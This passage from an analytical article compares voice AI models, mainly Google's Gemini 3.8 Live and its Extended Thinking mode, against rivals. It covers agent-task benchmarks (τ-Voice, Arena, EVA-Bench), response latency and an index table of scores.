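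Differences between the tasks explain much of the reversal. Arena scenarios are mostly short errands, and the judges look only at the final action. They also accept a misspelled name if the caller never spelled it out and the booking still went through. τ-Voice calls often combine several requests with company rules and bad audio, and the database has to be correct when the call ends. Extended Thinking's reasoning helps with calls like these but seems to be of little use for short errands.

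A cascade can also do well on agent tasks. In August, ElevenLabs' standard cascade completed 90.5% of its Arena tasks, ahead of both versions of 3.1 Flash Live and about four points below 3.8 Live's current score.

*EVA-Bench* (2026) again uses simulated callers, but it scores the conversation as well as the result. A program calls the agent with a goal, a personality and a synthetic voice, and the software accepts a call as valid only if the simulated caller behaved properly. EVA-A measures accuracy, and EVA-X measures the caller's experience. The benchmark can test cascades and speech-to-speech models in the same way. 3.8 Live ranked first, which suggests that it balances accuracy and the caller's experience well.

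### Response times

Artificial Analysis measures the average time from a Big Bench Audio question to the first audio in the reply. 3.8 Live takes 1.18 seconds, and Extended Thinking at its high level takes 1.35 seconds, only 0.17 seconds longer.

The trade-off between speed and accuracy is much smaller than it was with 3.1 Flash Live. 3.8 Live starts responding about 0.2 seconds later than 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal level, but answers 91.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 71.3% for the older model. Extended Thinking starts in less than half the time the older model takes at its high level, although the first sound from Extended Thinking may be only a filler.

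Callers should also expect longer waits than these on a real line. In the freight study, GPT-Live took a median of 2.13 seconds to make its first sound, while Artificial Analysis reports 1.24 to 1.34 seconds for the two versions of GPT-Live-1 it tests.

Gemini 4 Live starts speaking after 0.39 seconds at its high level. Of the models Artificial Analysis has timed, only Raon SpeechChat is faster, and it gets just 57.5% of the reasoning questions right.

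### Standings against rivals

The index gives equal weight to Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice, Arena preference and Arena task success. Google launched Extended Thinking as the new leader, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 Astra. By the time of the Chinese edition, it was fourth, behind Phonic 1, Grok Voice 3.0 and GPT-Live-1 Astra. In early December it is eighth and 3.8 Live is ninth. The table shows the best version from each of the leading companies, along with Google's earlier models:

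| Model | Index | Big Bench Audio | τ-Voice 1.0 | Arena task success | First audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1, high | 90.1 | 99.5% | 82.8% | 93.0% | 0.80 s |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 85.5 | 98.5% | 71.6% | 94.8% | 0.81 s |
| Gemini 4 Live, high | 84.7 | 98.3% | 75.0% | 90.8% | 0.39 s |
| GPT-Live-1 Astra, medium | 83.3 | 90.1% | 74.5% | 88.3% | 1.34 s |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | 80.1 | 98.8% | 47.6% | 88.5% | 0.57 s |
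| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, high | 79.1 | 97.7% | 68.6% | 86.0% | 1.35 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 76.0 | 91.7% | 30.1% | 94.6% | 1.18 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 70.9 | 96.6% | 37.7% | 73.1% | 2.99 s |

Extended Thinking's score on Artificial Analysis' index fell from 82.6 to 79.1, although its scores on Big Bench Audio and τ-Voice 1.0 didn't change. Its Arena task success fell from 89.1% to 86.0%, which accounts for 0.8 points of the drop. The index now uses τ-Voice 2.0, according to *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*, the Japanese edition of the firm's methodology. If that change explains the rest of the drop, Extended Thinking scores about 58% on τ-Voice 2.0, and 3.8 Live scores about 35% by the same calculation.

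τ-Voice 2.0 has 50 tasks for each of the three companies and a newer model, GPT-5.5, as the caller. Artificial Analysis throws out and repeats calls in which the simulated customer contradicts its instructions, so fewer failures should be the caller's fault.

Comparisons with GPT-Live-1 need some care because it passes hard questions to a separate reasoning model. In τ-Voice 2.0, it also receives extra instructions to do so, while other models get only the standard prompt. Its earlier τ-Voice score came from a single trial. The 0.6-point gap between GPT-Live-1 and Extended Thinking in the Chinese edition is too small to show which is better.

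The gap to the leaders is larger. Phonic 1.1 completes 14 percentage points more of the τ-Voice 1.0 tasks than Extended Thinking and starts speaking half a second sooner. For simple errands, though, 3.8 Live nearly matches the best models. Grok Voice 3.0 leads it by only 0.2 points on Arena task success, and human callers like the two equally well.
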